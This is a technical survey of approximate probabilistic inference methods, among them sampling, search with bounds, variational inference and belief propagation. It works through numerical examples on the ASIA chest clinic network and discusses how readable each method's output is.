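Probabilistic programming languages let a user write a model as a program that makes random choices. Gen, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at MIT presented in 2019, records each run of the program in a *trace*, which lists each random choice under a name the user picked for it. For ASIA, a trace might contain entries for smoking, tuberculosis and lung cancer. A user can look up any entry, change it and have Gen calculate how the trace's probability changes.

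Gen also lets users write their own inference steps, which is called *programmable inference*. For ASIA, a user could write a step that swaps lung cancer for tuberculosis, much as a doctor considers whether a patient has the other disease instead. For a smoker who has not been to Asia, the prior probability of cancer without tuberculosis is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, and that of tuberculosis without cancer is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The X-ray fits both equally well, so a standard rule accepts the swap to tuberculosis with probability 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, and always accepts the swap back.

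This makes each move meaningful, and a colleague can review the list of moves much as she would other code. The moves still occur in random order, and the acceptance rule does not ensure that they reach every kind of patient. A program that only swaps the two diseases would never visit a patient who has neither, and would overestimate the probability of lung cancer for the same reason the stuck Gibbs chain does.

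### Reified context models

In *Reified Context Models*, Steinhardt and Liang (2015) tried to avoid missing any regions. They worked on tasks such as reading a handwritten word, where a program has to choose a sequence of letters. Beam search, a common method, builds the sequence from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings. Steinhardt and Liang argued that beam search, Markov chain Monte Carlo and sequential Monte Carlo all cover only a small part of the possible outputs, which makes their confidence estimates too high.

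Their method keeps patterns, called *contexts*, instead of specific beginnings. The context ★o, for example, covers every two-letter beginning whose second letter is "o". At each position, the program:

1. extends every context it has kept by every possible next letter;
2. calculates the probability of each extended context under the model so far;
3. keeps the most probable ones, along with a catch-all context that covers every sequence;
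4. merges each discarded context into the smallest remaining one that contains it.

Likely beginnings of sequences get detailed contexts and unlikely ones share coarse contexts, but every sequence has a context. "Reified" means the context is itself a variable in the model. Once the program has chosen the contexts, it can calculate probabilities in the resulting model exactly.

On a handwriting test, the method used 10 contexts per position, plus the catch-all, and beam search kept 10 beginnings. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 88.5% and 87.1%. Steinhardt and Liang then sorted the predictions by confidence and measured the share of words each method could answer before its accuracy fell below 99%. The share was 16% for beam search, 82% for the new method, and 86% for a beam of 200, which they treated as nearly exact. The smaller beam search made mistakes even among its most confident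 predictions. On a speech task, one version of beam search found a usable match between sounds and text for only 2 of 746 training examples, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

The contexts might also make the inference easier to inspect, since a user can check how much probability the method assigns to each one, including the catch-all. But covering a region does not guarantee that its probability is right. Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge that their method has no inference error in the usual sense, because it does exact inference in a model that it chooses as it runs, and that a poor choice of contexts instead makes the predictions worse. They tested the accuracy of the predictions but did not ask people to read the contexts.

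### How many draws a decision needs

A rough estimate may be good enough if the aim is to make a decision. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, considered someone who has to choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. She draws k possible states of the world from the posterior and picks the option that is correct in most of them. If the better option has probability p of being correct, and most of her draws favour it with probability q, then she chooses correctly with probability

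qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one draw from the posterior, the probability q of choosing the more likely of two answers equals that answer's posterior probability, p. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. On average, guessing at random is right 50% of the time, and choosing the more likely answer under the exact posterior is right 75% of the time. Following one draw is right 66.7% of the time and following the majority of three draws 70%, so the first draw provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

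Draws also take time that could go into other decisions. Vul and colleagues give the example of someone with 100 seconds who earns $1 for each correct choice, loses nothing for a wrong one, and needs one second to act. Random guessing earns her about $50. If a draw also takes a second, she can make only 50 informed choices, which earn at most $50. When a wrong choice loses as much as a right one earns, they find that one draw per decision is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing. They suggest this could explain why individual judgments often look like one or two draws from a posterior, while the average over many people looks like the whole distribution.

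This result applies to choices, and a few draws still give a poor estimate of a probability. A single draw from ASIA's posterior either has lung cancer or does not, so it estimates the probability as 100% or 0%. Vul and colleagues cite textbook advice that 100 draws are often enough for reasonable inference but that 2,500 or more may be necessary to avoid discounting rare events. A few draws also work less well for choices when p is around 0.7, where the better option is clearly better but far from certain. For a smoker with an abnormal X-ray, a decision about whether she has lung cancer is right 64.6% of the time when based on the exact posterior and 54.3% of the time when based on one draw.

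The analysis also assumes that the draws come from the true posterior, although in ASIA rejection sampling has to simulate about nine patients for each such draw. It treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true in medicine. About 9% of patients with an abnormal X-ray have tuberculosis, so there is a 38% chance that ten posterior draws include no case of it, and a doctor relying on them might let an infectious patient go home. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people's tendency to give extreme events too much weight may be a rational use of limited time. A sampler can similarly draw tuberculosis more often than its probability warrants and give those draws smaller weights.

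### Listing the most probable scenarios

A program that searches for the most probable scenarios gives the same list every time. Henrion and Druzdzel took up such lists as a form of explanation after recording people thinking aloud about problems like Harry's sneezing. Some people traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next. More often, people made up one or two complete stories that fitted the evidence and compared them.

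QIQ, their program, is designed to make its scenarios read like such stories. It puts causes before effects and uses "but" to mark an event that is surprising given the earlier ones, as when a cat is present but causes no allergy. It then explains why one scenario is more probable than another by comparing only the events whose probabilities differ by a factor of more than 1.2. When Harry also finds paw marks and hears barking, the probability of a cold is 44%. QIQ's explanation is that a cold is much less likely in advance than no cold (0.08 against 0.92), which outweighs the low probability of a cat (0.10 against 0.90).

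The same comparison works well for ASIA. Before the X-ray, having neither disease is 17.2 times as probable as having only lung cancer. An abnormal X-ray is 19.6 times as probable with lung cancer as with neither disease. After an abnormal X-ray, lung cancer alone is therefore slightly more probable than neither disease, by a factor of 19.6/17.2 = 1.14, which a doctor can check in her head.

These two cases account for 90.8% of the probability and imply the 53.3% calculated earlier. But neither includes tuberculosis, so a doctor who reads only them would have no reason to order a tuberculosis test. Henrion and Druzdzel warned that ignoring a likely scenario can lead to severe bias.

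Describing the patients in more detail makes the omission worse. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* lists the three most probable combinations of lung cancer, tuberculosis and bronchitis for an abnormal X-ray. With their probabilities expressed as posteriors, these are lung cancer with bronchitis (27.7%), none of the three diseases (23.6%) and lung cancer alone (20.7%). (The published table has bronchitis in the second combination, but the probability it gives matches patients without bronchitis.) Bronchitis alone is fourth, at 18.8%. Tuberculosis was third when the list ignored bronchitis, but now it doesn't appear until fifth place, at 4.9%. It drops because including bronchitis splits each earlier combination into two, one with bronchitis and one without, even though bronchitis has no effect on the X-ray.

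The same paper shows that this kind of splitting can even reverse the most probable explanation. In its example, Mr. Smith comes back alive from a vacation that he spent either at home or hiking, and he hikes more often when he is healthy. If "hiking" is a single option, the most probable scenario is that he was healthy and hiked. If the model splits hiking into 100 equally likely trails and nothing else changes, each healthy hiking scenario has a probability of under 1%, and the most probable scenario is that he was unhealthy and stayed at home.

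### The most relevant explanation

The paper's alternative, *most relevant explanation*, ranks partial scenarios by how strongly the evidence supports them. The score, called the generalised Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. It is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the explanation's odds. For an abnormal X-ray:

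| Explanation | If true | If false | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 98% | 6.0% | 16.4 | 48.9% |
| Tuberculosis | 98% | 10.1% | 9.7 | 9.2% |
| Neither disease | 5% | 98% | 0.05 | 42.4% |

Tuberculosis is now second, and the list does not need to mention bronchitis. Irrelevant details lower the score. "Lung cancer and no tuberculosis" scores 16.3, slightly less than lung cancer alone, so the shorter explanation ranks higher. The method also handles explaining away. Once an explanation includes lung cancer, adding tuberculosis does not make the X-ray result any more probable, and both diseases together score only 8.9.

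When the program lists several explanations, it drops any that only add to or subtract from a better one. Without this rule, the top four explanations for a current flowing through a faulty circuit all had the same pair of defective gates, and differed only in whether they included some other gate as working. The list contains three different faults when the rule is applied.

However, a high score does not mean that an explanation is probable. Tuberculosis scores well because the X-ray raises its probability from 1% to 9%, but it is still unlikely. "Neither disease" has a probability of 42.4% but a score far below 1, because an abnormal X-ray makes it less likely. This ranking might help a doctor decide what to test for, but if she used it to decide what to tell the patient, she could leave out the second most likely possibility, that the X-ray was a false alarm.

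### Searching with bounds

A list becomes much more useful if the program can also put an upper limit on the probability it has left out. In ASIA, suppose it has examined only "lung cancer only" and "neither disease". Multiplying each prior by the chance of an abnormal X-ray gives 0.0533 and 0.0468. The remaining patients, who all have tuberculosis, make up 1.04% of the population, so they could add at most 0.0104 even if every one of them had an abnormal X-ray. The posterior probability of lung cancer would then be 0.0533/0.1105 = 48.3% if none of these patients had lung cancer, and 57.7% if all of them did. The exact answer must lie between the two. The doctor still doesn't know that the omitted patients have tuberculosis, but she can see that the 53.3% estimate from the two listed scenarios could be several points out.

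Henrion's TopN program does this on QMR-BN, where there are 2⁵⁷⁶ combinations of diseases. Two combinations are easy to compare even when the probability of either is hard to calculate, because the total probability of the findings cancels out. The search starts with no diseases and adds them one at a time. Under the network's assumptions, a disease never does more to explain the findings when added to a larger set than when added to a smaller one. The same pattern appears in ASIA, where adding tuberculosis to a scenario without lung cancer multiplies the scenario's relative probability by 0.21, but adding it to one with lung cancer multiplies it by only 0.01. TopN can therefore rule out whole branches of the search without examining them. It first searches the branch that could contain the most unexamined probability, and the bounds narrow as it works.

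Henrion tested TopN on 12 published medical cases that an exact method could also solve. TopN took 18 seconds on average, while sampling had needed 94 minutes on a machine about three times as fast. Its best estimates had a typical error of about one percentage point. The bounds were much less informative, because the unexamined combinations could have held up to 31% of the probability on average and up to 100% in the worst case, which is useless to a doctor. The estimates were good because the examined combinations happened to be representative, and Henrion noted that this may not always be so.

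*Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2013), a paper from the late 1980s, computes guaranteed bounds differently. Its method splits the problem into separate cases that are each easy to solve and starts with those expected to affect the answer most. The bounds never widen as the method runs, and they converge to the exact answer if it finishes. A user who stops it early still has a correct range, though it may be wide.

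### Top-k proofs

Probabilistic logic programming can produce a list of arguments for a conclusion. In ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced in 2007, a program consists of logical rules and of facts that are each true with some probability. A *proof* is a set of facts from which the conclusion follows. The conclusion's probability is the probability that at least one proof holds. There may be too many proofs to examine, so some systems keep only the k most probable.

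In a simplified version of ASIA, an abnormal X-ray has three proofs:

- The patient has lung cancer and the X-ray detects it (5.39%).
- She has neither disease and the X-ray gives a false alarm (4.68%).
- She has tuberculosis and the X-ray detects it (1.02%).

A proof includes only the facts required to reach its conclusion. Bronchitis therefore does not appear in these proofs, and the first proof covers patients with lung cancer whether or not they also have tuberculosis. This means that proofs can overlap. Someone with both diseases satisfies the first and the third, so adding the three percentages counts that person twice and gives 11.09% instead of the correct 11.03%. Systems that use top-k proofs have to correct for this, and the correction can take a lot of computation when k is large.

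Leaving out proofs can only lower the estimated probability of a conclusion, so the top two proofs give a guaranteed minimum of 10.07% for the abnormal X-ray. A posterior has no such guarantee, because it divides one of these estimates by another. With k = 2, the probability of lung cancer given the X-ray is estimated as 5.39/10.07 = 53.5%, which is too high because the denominator is too small. With k = 3, the list includes tuberculosis and the posterior is exact.

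## Variational inference

Variational inference turns inference into optimisation. The program looks in a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior, whereas sampling and search build an answer from individual scenarios. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) write in *Variational Inference* that this tends to be faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo but, unlike Markov chain Monte Carlo, is not guaranteed to approach the exact answer in the long run. When they grouped 10,000 images by colour, their variational method was orders of magnitude faster than a general-purpose sampler.

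The result can also be easy to read. For a diagnostic network, it might be a single probability for each disease.

### The evidence lower bound

Let x be the findings, z the unobserved variables and q(z) a candidate approximation. Variational inference usually measures closeness with the version of the KL divergence that weights each case by q:

KL = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / P(z | x)]

The program cannot calculate this directly, because P(z | x) is the posterior it is trying to find. But P(z | x) equals P(z, x) / P(x), and P(z, x) is just a product of table entries. Substituting and rearranging gives

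ln P(x) = ELBO + KL, where ELBO = Σ q(z) ln P(z, x) − Σ q(z) ln q(z)

P(x) does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln P(x). Its full name is therefore the *evidence lower bound*, where "evidence" means the log probability of the findings. The first sum in the ELBO is larger when q puts more probability on scenarios that are probable under the model and fit the findings, and the second is larger when q spreads its probability more widely.

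The program can calculate the ELBO but not, in general, ln P(x), so it can detect when q has stopped improving but can't measure how far q still is from the posterior.

### Mean-field updates

The simplest common choice is the *mean-field* family, which treats the unobserved variables as independent, so that q(z) = q₁(z₁) × q₂(z₂) × … The program improves one factor at a time and holds the others fixed. The part of the ELBO that depends on factor j is

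Σ qⱼ(zⱼ) A(zⱼ) − Σ qⱼ(zⱼ) ln qⱼ(zⱼ)

where A(zⱼ) is the average of ln P(z, x) over the other variables, using their current factors. Apart from a constant, this expression is minus the KL divergence between qⱼ and the distribution proportional to exp(A(zⱼ)). It is therefore largest when the two are equal:

qⱼ(zⱼ) ∝ exp(A(zⱼ))

For a yes/no variable, the new log-odds are the average of the log-odds it would have if the other variables were known. Blei and colleagues point out that Gibbs sampling uses the same conditional distributions but draws a random value from each instead of averaging its logarithm.

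No update can lower the ELBO, so repeated updates lead to a local maximum, though not always the global one. Blei and colleagues fitted one model from ten random starting points and reached ten different ELBO values.

### Mean-field on the chest clinic

Suppose a patient at the ASIA clinic has an abnormal X-ray. As with Gibbs sampling, we first sum out every unobserved variable except tuberculosis and lung cancer, including "either". If we kept "either" as a third independent variable, the best fit would give lung cancer a probability of 100%, because a mean-field distribution can assign zero probability to the impossible combinations only by fixing some variables.

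If the patient does not have tuberculosis, the X-ray adds ln(0.98/0.05) = 2.98 to the log-odds of lung cancer. If she does, it adds nothing. The same is true with the diseases reversed. Let c and t be the current probabilities of cancer and tuberculosis. The updates are

log-odds of cancer = −2.84 + 2.98 × (1 − t)

log-odds of tuberculosis = −4.56 + 2.98 × (1 − c)

| Round | Lung cancer | Tuberculosis |
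|---|---|---|
| Start (priors) | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 50.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Exact posterior | 48.9% | 9.2% |

Further rounds change almost nothing, and any other starting point leads to the same result. Lung cancer is only 1.1 percentage points too high, but tuberculosis has less than half its correct probability. The combinations show why:

| Case | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
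|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer only | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Neither disease | 42.4% | 47.8% |
| Tuberculosis only | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| Both | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The approximation treats the diseases as independent and gives cancer a probability of 50%, so it must divide the tuberculosis patients equally between those with and without cancer. In the exact posterior, tuberculosis alone is 17 times as probable as both diseases together. This version of the KL divergence heavily penalises probability placed on unlikely cases, so the best fit lowers the overall probability of tuberculosis. An independent distribution with the correct probabilities, 48.9% for cancer and 9.2% for tuberculosis, would have a divergence of 0.073, which is worse than the fitted distribution's 0.054.

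The approximation makes a larger error when new evidence arrives. If a test confirms tuberculosis, a doctor using the fitted approximation will still find a 50% probability of lung cancer, because the approximation treats the two diseases as independent. The exact probability is 5.5%, because tuberculosis already accounts for the evidence that had suggested cancer, an effect called explaining away.

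Refitting with the new evidence fixes this. Setting t to 1 in the first update gives log-odds of −2.84, or a probability of 5.5%, and setting it to 0 gives 53.3%. Both results are exact. With more unobserved variables, the refitted answers would be approximate too, but they would still change with the test result.

This makes mean-field inference less transparent than it looks. The independence assumption is explicit, and the doctor can check with a calculator that 50.0% and 4.4% satisfy both equations, but she can't tell from either which answers the assumption has made less accurate. It causes no error before the X-ray, and afterwards the error varies from one question to the next.

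Refitting can also reveal the problem. The probability of tuberculosis is 1.0% with cancer confirmed and 17.1% with cancer ruled out. Weighting these by the fitted 50% probability of cancer gives 9.1%, about twice the 4.4% in the original fit. A program could report this mismatch, but it would need to run extra fits.

### Structured families

*Structured* variational inference keeps some of the dependencies. For the two diseases, q could consist of a probability for cancer and separate probabilities for tuberculosis with and without cancer. This takes three numbers instead of two and can match the posterior exactly. A reader can also see from these numbers that finding cancer makes tuberculosis less likely.

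With 20 diseases, mean-field needs 20 numbers, but a family that allows every possible dependence needs 1,048,575, which brings back the original problem. A *star* is a compromise in which one variable, the root, can influence all the others, but the others are independent of each other given the root. It needs 39 numbers for the same 20 diseases. The user must choose the root, and the approximation still misses any interactions among the other variables.

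Blei and colleagues warn that richer families may be more accurate but are harder to optimise. In *Theory and computation for structured variational inference*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved that the best-fitting star is unique when the posterior is continuous and log-concave (roughly, it has a single, well-behaved peak). Under a further condition on the root, their error bound depends only on interactions among the other variables, whereas the mean-field bound also includes interactions with the root. They give an algorithm with a guarantee but leave more complicated structures for future work. The theory does not cover networks of yes/no variables such as ASIA.

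For continuous variables, mean-field approximations are usually overconfident. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.9, the mean-field fit gets both averages right but makes each standard deviation 44% of its true size. In an example with correlated parameters from *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), the mean-field fit stays too compact even after many iterations, while a "full-rank" fit, which allows correlations between all the parameters, comes very close to the posterior after 10,000 iterations.

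Researchers are still looking for better compromises. *Structured Nonparametric Variational Inference for Dependent Latent Modeling* (2026) uses flexible curves called splines to represent dependencies without fixing the posterior's shape in advance. *Amortized Structured Stochastic Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (2026) lets the approximation for each data point depend on variables shared by the whole model, but this introduces an average with no exact formula. These changes are meant to improve accuracy, but a posterior made of splines may be harder to interpret than a list of independent probabilities.

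### Simplifying a medical network one finding at a time

Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, a paper first published in 1999, simplified the model instead of assuming an independent posterior. QMR-DT is a version of the internal medicine network that Henrion searched with TopN. Each disease a patient has gets an independent chance to cause a finding, so the finding is absent only if all of them fail:

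P(finding absent | diseases) = exp(−θ₀ − Σ θⱼdⱼ)

Here dⱼ is 1 if the patient has disease j and 0 otherwise, θⱼ measures how strongly the disease causes the finding, and θ₀ covers other causes. An absent finding is easy to include because the expression splits into a separate factor for each disease. The probability of a positive finding is one minus this expression. That difference does not split, and each additional positive finding can double the number of terms. Jaakkola and Jordan studied difficult teaching cases with a median of 36 positive findings, and estimated that an exact method designed for this network would take an average of 50 years to solve them.

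Jaakkola and Jordan's method uses the curve ln(1 − e⁻ˣ), which gives the log probability of a positive finding when x = θ₀ + Σ θⱼdⱼ. The curve bends downwards, so a tangent line never falls below it. Replacing the curve with a tangent of slope ξ gives an upper bound on the probability of the finding. The finding then adds a fixed amount, ξθⱼ, to the log-odds of each disease j. They call this *delinking* the finding from the graph. The program chooses the slopes that make the overall bound as tight as possible for the patient.

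A delinked finding therefore adds points to each disease's score, although the points change from one patient to another. Like the fixed scoring sheet, it cannot represent explaining away. This can cause large errors in a small network. To fit ASIA's X-ray to the formula, we have to raise the chance of an abnormal result in a patient with both diseases from 98% to 99.96%. Delinking the X-ray then adds 1.7 to the log-odds of each disease and puts the probability of lung cancer at 24%, half the exact value.

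Jaakkola and Jordan argued that the approximation should work better in dense networks, where sums over many causes become predictable. Their program starts with all the positive findings delinked, measures how much restoring each one would tighten the bound, and then treats the most important ones exactly while the rest stay delinked.

Four of the 48 cases had few enough positive findings to solve exactly, which took 26.9 seconds on average. The variational method took 0.11 seconds with eight findings treated exactly and 0.85 seconds with twelve. With eight, a doctor would have had to read the top 23 diseases on the program's list to find the 20 most probable. If the program had used only those eight findings, she would have had to read more than 50, so the delinked findings improved the ranking considerably.

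Most of the other cases were too large for an exact check. Jaakkola and Jordan ran likelihood weighting twice with 400,000 samples, but the two runs often disagreed, and many of their estimates fell outside the variational bounds on the probability of the findings. They kept the 24 cases in which both runs fell approximately within the bounds and used those samples as the reference. To find the 20 most probable diseases, a doctor would have needed the top 30 from the variational method, or the top 70 from a sampler that ran about 30 times as long. The result is promising, but it leaves out the half of the cases where the sampler and the bounds disagreed, which may have been the hardest.

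The estimates for individual diseases have no guarantee, but the program can combine upper and lower bounds to get a range guaranteed to contain each disease's true probability. Across all cases, the range was tight for about a third of the diseases and useless for nearly half, partly because the exact subroutine ran out of numerical precision. Even so, the doctor can use these ranges to see which probabilities she can rely on, which she could not do with the mean-field answer for ASIA.

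### A posterior designed to be read

Seitz chose a variational family partly so that people could understand it. Seitz (2021), in *Self-explaining variational posterior distributions for Gaussian Process models*, worked with Gaussian processes, which make predictions by assigning probabilities to many possible functions. An ordinary Gaussian process does not show how much each input contributed to a prediction. Seitz restricted the approximation to functions of the form

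f(x) = f₁(x) × x₁ + … + f_K(x) × x_K

Each input has its own coefficient, which can vary between cases. For a house price, the model might multiply the number of rooms by one coefficient and the local crime rate by another. The contributions add up exactly to the average prediction, so the explanation error, as defined earlier, is zero.

In one variant, the prior has the same readable form as the approximation, and an expert can use it to state beliefs about individual inputs, such as that more rooms probably raise the price. In a second, the prior describes only the function as a whole, so the readable form comes entirely from the approximation. The third combines both kinds of prior knowledge.

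Seitz tested the first variant on four standard datasets against a self-explaining neural network, which uses the same formula without the probabilities. The instability score measures how much the coefficients change between similar cases. Lower is better for both measures.

| Dataset | Error, network | Error, Seitz | Instability, network | Instability, Seitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.133 | 0.166 | 0.279 | 0.215 |
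| Concrete | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.278 | 0.212 |
| Red wine | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.254 | 0.070 |
| White wine | 0.736 | 0.686 | 0.315 | 0.084 |

The differences in error are small compared with their variation between test runs, but the coefficients are clearly steadier. However, Seitz tested the other two variants only on the artificial curve y = 0.25x². He did not compare any of the variants with an ordinary Gaussian process on the real datasets, so the effect of the readable form on accuracy is unknown. He also did not test whether people understood the coefficients.

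The curve y = 0.25x² fits the required form with a coefficient of 0.25x, which is 0.5 at x = 2. Someone used to linear regression would expect y to rise by 0.5 for each unit of x, but near that point it rises at a rate of 1 because the coefficient is rising too. The explanation gives the right total but can mislead a reader about what would happen if an input changed.

### Predicting through a chain of questions

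In Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, the explanation is a short series of questions and answers. The user supplies a set of questions that people can understand, such as whether a patient has a certain symptom. An older procedure called Information Pursuit then repeats three steps:

1. Choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most, given the answers so far.
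2. Look up the answer and update the probabilities.
3. Stop when one label is probable enough, or when further questions would add almost nothing.

In ASIA, after an abnormal X-ray, the best next question about lung cancer is whether the patient smokes. The answer reduces the uncertainty by 0.12 nats on average. A test for tuberculosis reduces it by only 0.05 nats, because the result is usually negative.

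Calculating these reductions for images or hundreds of symptoms used to require a joint model of all the answers and slow sampling. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead train two neural networks, one to choose the next question and the other to predict the label from the answers. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the label's distribution given the complete input and its predicted distribution given the answers so far plus the new one. They prove that with ideal networks, the solution to this minimisation always chooses the most informative question. On handwritten digits, each step took 0.11 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for the older method.

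"Variational" has a broader meaning here, because the networks replace a difficult calculation with an optimisation but do not fit a new distribution for each case. Training a network in advance to perform inference is a form of amortised inference.

| Task | Questions asked, on average | Questions available | Accuracy | Accuracy of an unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.3 | 676 | 97.1% | 99.8% |
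| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9.8 | 49 | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| Bird species | 18.8 | 312 | 75.2% | 82.7% |
| News topics | 195.9 | 1,000 | 67.2% | 86.5% |

The loss in accuracy from using the question format varies a lot. News topics do worst because each question is only about whether a certain word appears, which ignores word order. Even with all 1,000 answers, accuracy is only 71.2%. A chain of 196 questions is also too long to work well as an explanation.

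The method did better on medical diagnosis. On a synthetic dataset with 200 diseases, it was right 68.1% of the time after 20 questions, compared with 55.6% for a method that modelled the answers together. On two real datasets with about 500 training cases each, it was slightly less accurate, at 70.6% against 72.6% and 80.6% against 81.1%.

In one synthetic case, a patient reports itchy skin, and the early questions are about other skin symptoms. After the patient says yes to painful urination, two main possibilities remain, and later answers raise the probability of genital herpes to 80%. A doctor could object that a question was irrelevant, or that an answer moved the probabilities in the wrong direction.

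Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the chain of questions and answers a complete explanation because the prediction depends only on those answers. But the chain leaves out how deep networks choose the questions and turn the answers into probabilities, and a reader cannot work through either step by hand. If painful urination raised the probability of herpes too much, the chain would show the increase but not its cause.

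Later research has connected the method to large pretrained models. A 2024 follow-up, *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit*, uses large language and vision models for image classification. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) combines the question-asking approach with conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

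## Message passing and tracing evidence along paths

Belief propagation, the best-known message-passing method, attaches each intermediate number, or message, to a particular link in the network, so a reader could in principle follow the evidence from a finding to the target one link at a time. In practice, there are too many messages to read, and they can be wrong in networks with loops. Since the late 1980s, researchers have been trying to turn these messages into something more like explanations.

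### The message equations

Judea Pearl introduced belief propagation in the 1980s. It is easiest to describe on a *factor graph*, which has one node for each variable, one node for each probability table, and a link wherever a table involves a variable. A message is a list with one number for each value of a variable. A variable V sends this message to a table f:

m(V → f) = product of the messages to V from its other tables

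A table sends this message to a variable:

m(f → V) = Σ f × (product of the messages to f from its other variables)

The sum runs over all values of those other variables. An observed variable sends 1 for its observed value and 0 for the rest. The posterior of any variable is the product of all the messages it receives, rescaled to add up to 1.

For an ASIA patient with an abnormal X-ray, these are the messages that matter for lung cancer:

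| Message | Yes | No | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray table to "either" | 0.98 | 0.05 | Chance of an abnormal X-ray with and without either disease |
| Tuberculosis to the table for "either" | 0.0104 | 0.9896 | Share of patients with and without tuberculosis |
| Table for "either" to lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.0597 | Chance of an abnormal X-ray with and without lung cancer |
| Lung cancer table to lung cancer | 0.055 | 0.945 | Share of patients with and without lung cancer |

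Multiplying the last two rows gives 0.0539 and 0.0564, which normalize to 48.9%. Variable elimination produced the same numbers, but it would have to start again for a different target. Belief propagation needs only a few more messages, sent in the opposite direction, to also compute the 9.2% probability of tuberculosis.

Message passing gives exact answers whenever the graph has no loops. Cutting any link then splits the graph in two, and the message across that link summarizes everything in the sender's piece. No finding is in both pieces, so none is counted twice. A message also leaves out whatever the recipient sent, so the recipient doesn't get its own evidence back. One sweep of messages inward and one outward is enough to compute all the answers.

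### What loops do

When a graph contains a loop, belief propagation can count the same evidence more than once, because the evidence can travel round the loop and return to where it started. For example, three accounts on a review site might all be linked to one another. Linked accounts tend to be alike, so the model gives a weight of 0.9 to a pair with the same status and 0.1 to a pair with different ones. Account A has a 60% prior probability of fraud. The other two have 50%, so they contribute no information, and the exact answer for A is still 60%. In belief propagation, however, the evidence about A passes to its neighbours and returns to A from both sides. After one trip round the triangle, A's probability is 69.3%, and it settles at 76.7%.

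ASIA also has a loop, which runs through smoking, lung cancer, "either", shortness of breath and bronchitis. No evidence travels around it until someone observes shortness of breath, which is why the X-ray calculation was exact. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath, belief propagation converges to a 61.4% probability of lung cancer, while the exact probability is 62.1%.

*MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) describes the usual practice on such networks, which is to repeat the messages until they stop changing. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013), a paper from the late 1990s, cites a result that in networks with a single loop, the faster the messages converge, the more accurate the answer. Each trip round the loop removes about 97% of the remaining change in ASIA, but only 54% in the triangle of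 accounts.

For networks with many loops, Murphy and colleagues had to rely on experiments. They compared belief propagation with exact answers on a layered network of the kind used for images, on small random disease networks, and on ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients in intensive care. Belief propagation always converged on these networks, after 9 to 15 rounds on average, and its results were close to the exact ones.

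Loopy belief propagation failed on QMR-DT, the large internal medicine network. Murphy and colleagues ran the four cases that an exact method could solve, and none converged. The probabilities of nearly all the diseases alternated between two quite different values, and the correct value did not always lie between them. Diseases in QMR-DT have priors of around one in a thousand. When the researchers replaced these with random priors between 0 and 1, all four cases converged to accurate answers. When they gave the small random networks low priors, those networks began to oscillate. Weak links between diseases and findings had a similar effect.

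The obvious fixes for the oscillation did not work well. Averaging the two values gave poor estimates. Mixing each message with the previous one, a technique called momentum, made three of the four cases converge, but some of the resulting probabilities were badly wrong. Converging to a wrong answer is arguably worse for a user than oscillation, which at least shows that something has failed.

Another remedy is to pass messages between clusters of variables instead of single variables, as in *Join-Graph Propagation Algorithms* (2014). A cluster can contain a whole loop, so evidence no longer circulates around that loop. But a message about five yes/no variables is a list of 32 numbers, which is much harder to read than the two numbers for a single variable.

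### Reading one message and reading them all

Each message in the table above has a plain meaning that a doctor could check. A complete record would be harder to check because it would contain over 1,300 messages. ALARM has 46 arrows, and each carries two messages per round for about 15 rounds.

Loops also make individual messages harder to interpret. For the breathless patient, the message to lung cancer from the smoking side settles at 5.9%, up from the prior of 5.5%. The increase comes from her breathlessness, which suggests bronchitis and therefore smoking, but each trip round the loop adds a little of the same evidence again. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* that tracing a message back to its sources on a loop leads back to the message itself, so the explanation would be that "a user is fraudulent because it is fraudulent."

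Early researchers tried to explain the network one variable at a time. In Pearl's original equations, a variable's belief is proportional to its causal support, which comes from its parents, times its evidential support, which comes from its children. Sember and Zukerman (2013) used this to explain surprising results in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, a paper from around 1990. In their example, the causal support for one of three hypotheses rises by 10%, from 0.30 to 0.33, but its probability falls from 45.2% to 42.9%. This happens because the evidence has almost ruled out one of the other hypotheses, and causal support for the remaining rival has grown by 21%.

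This explains a single step well. Sember and Zukerman considered it suitable for only a few variables at a time and acknowledged that it leaves out interactions that may also matter.

An even earlier paper, Norton's *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems* (2013), linked such steps into chains. His program scored the effect of an event E on a hypothesis H by multiplying three numbers: a measure of their correlation, the change in H's probability and the change in E's. It then followed the largest effects from cause to cause. For example, a driver became more likely to get a ticket because he was more likely to be impaired, because he was more likely to be drunk, because he had had more drinks.

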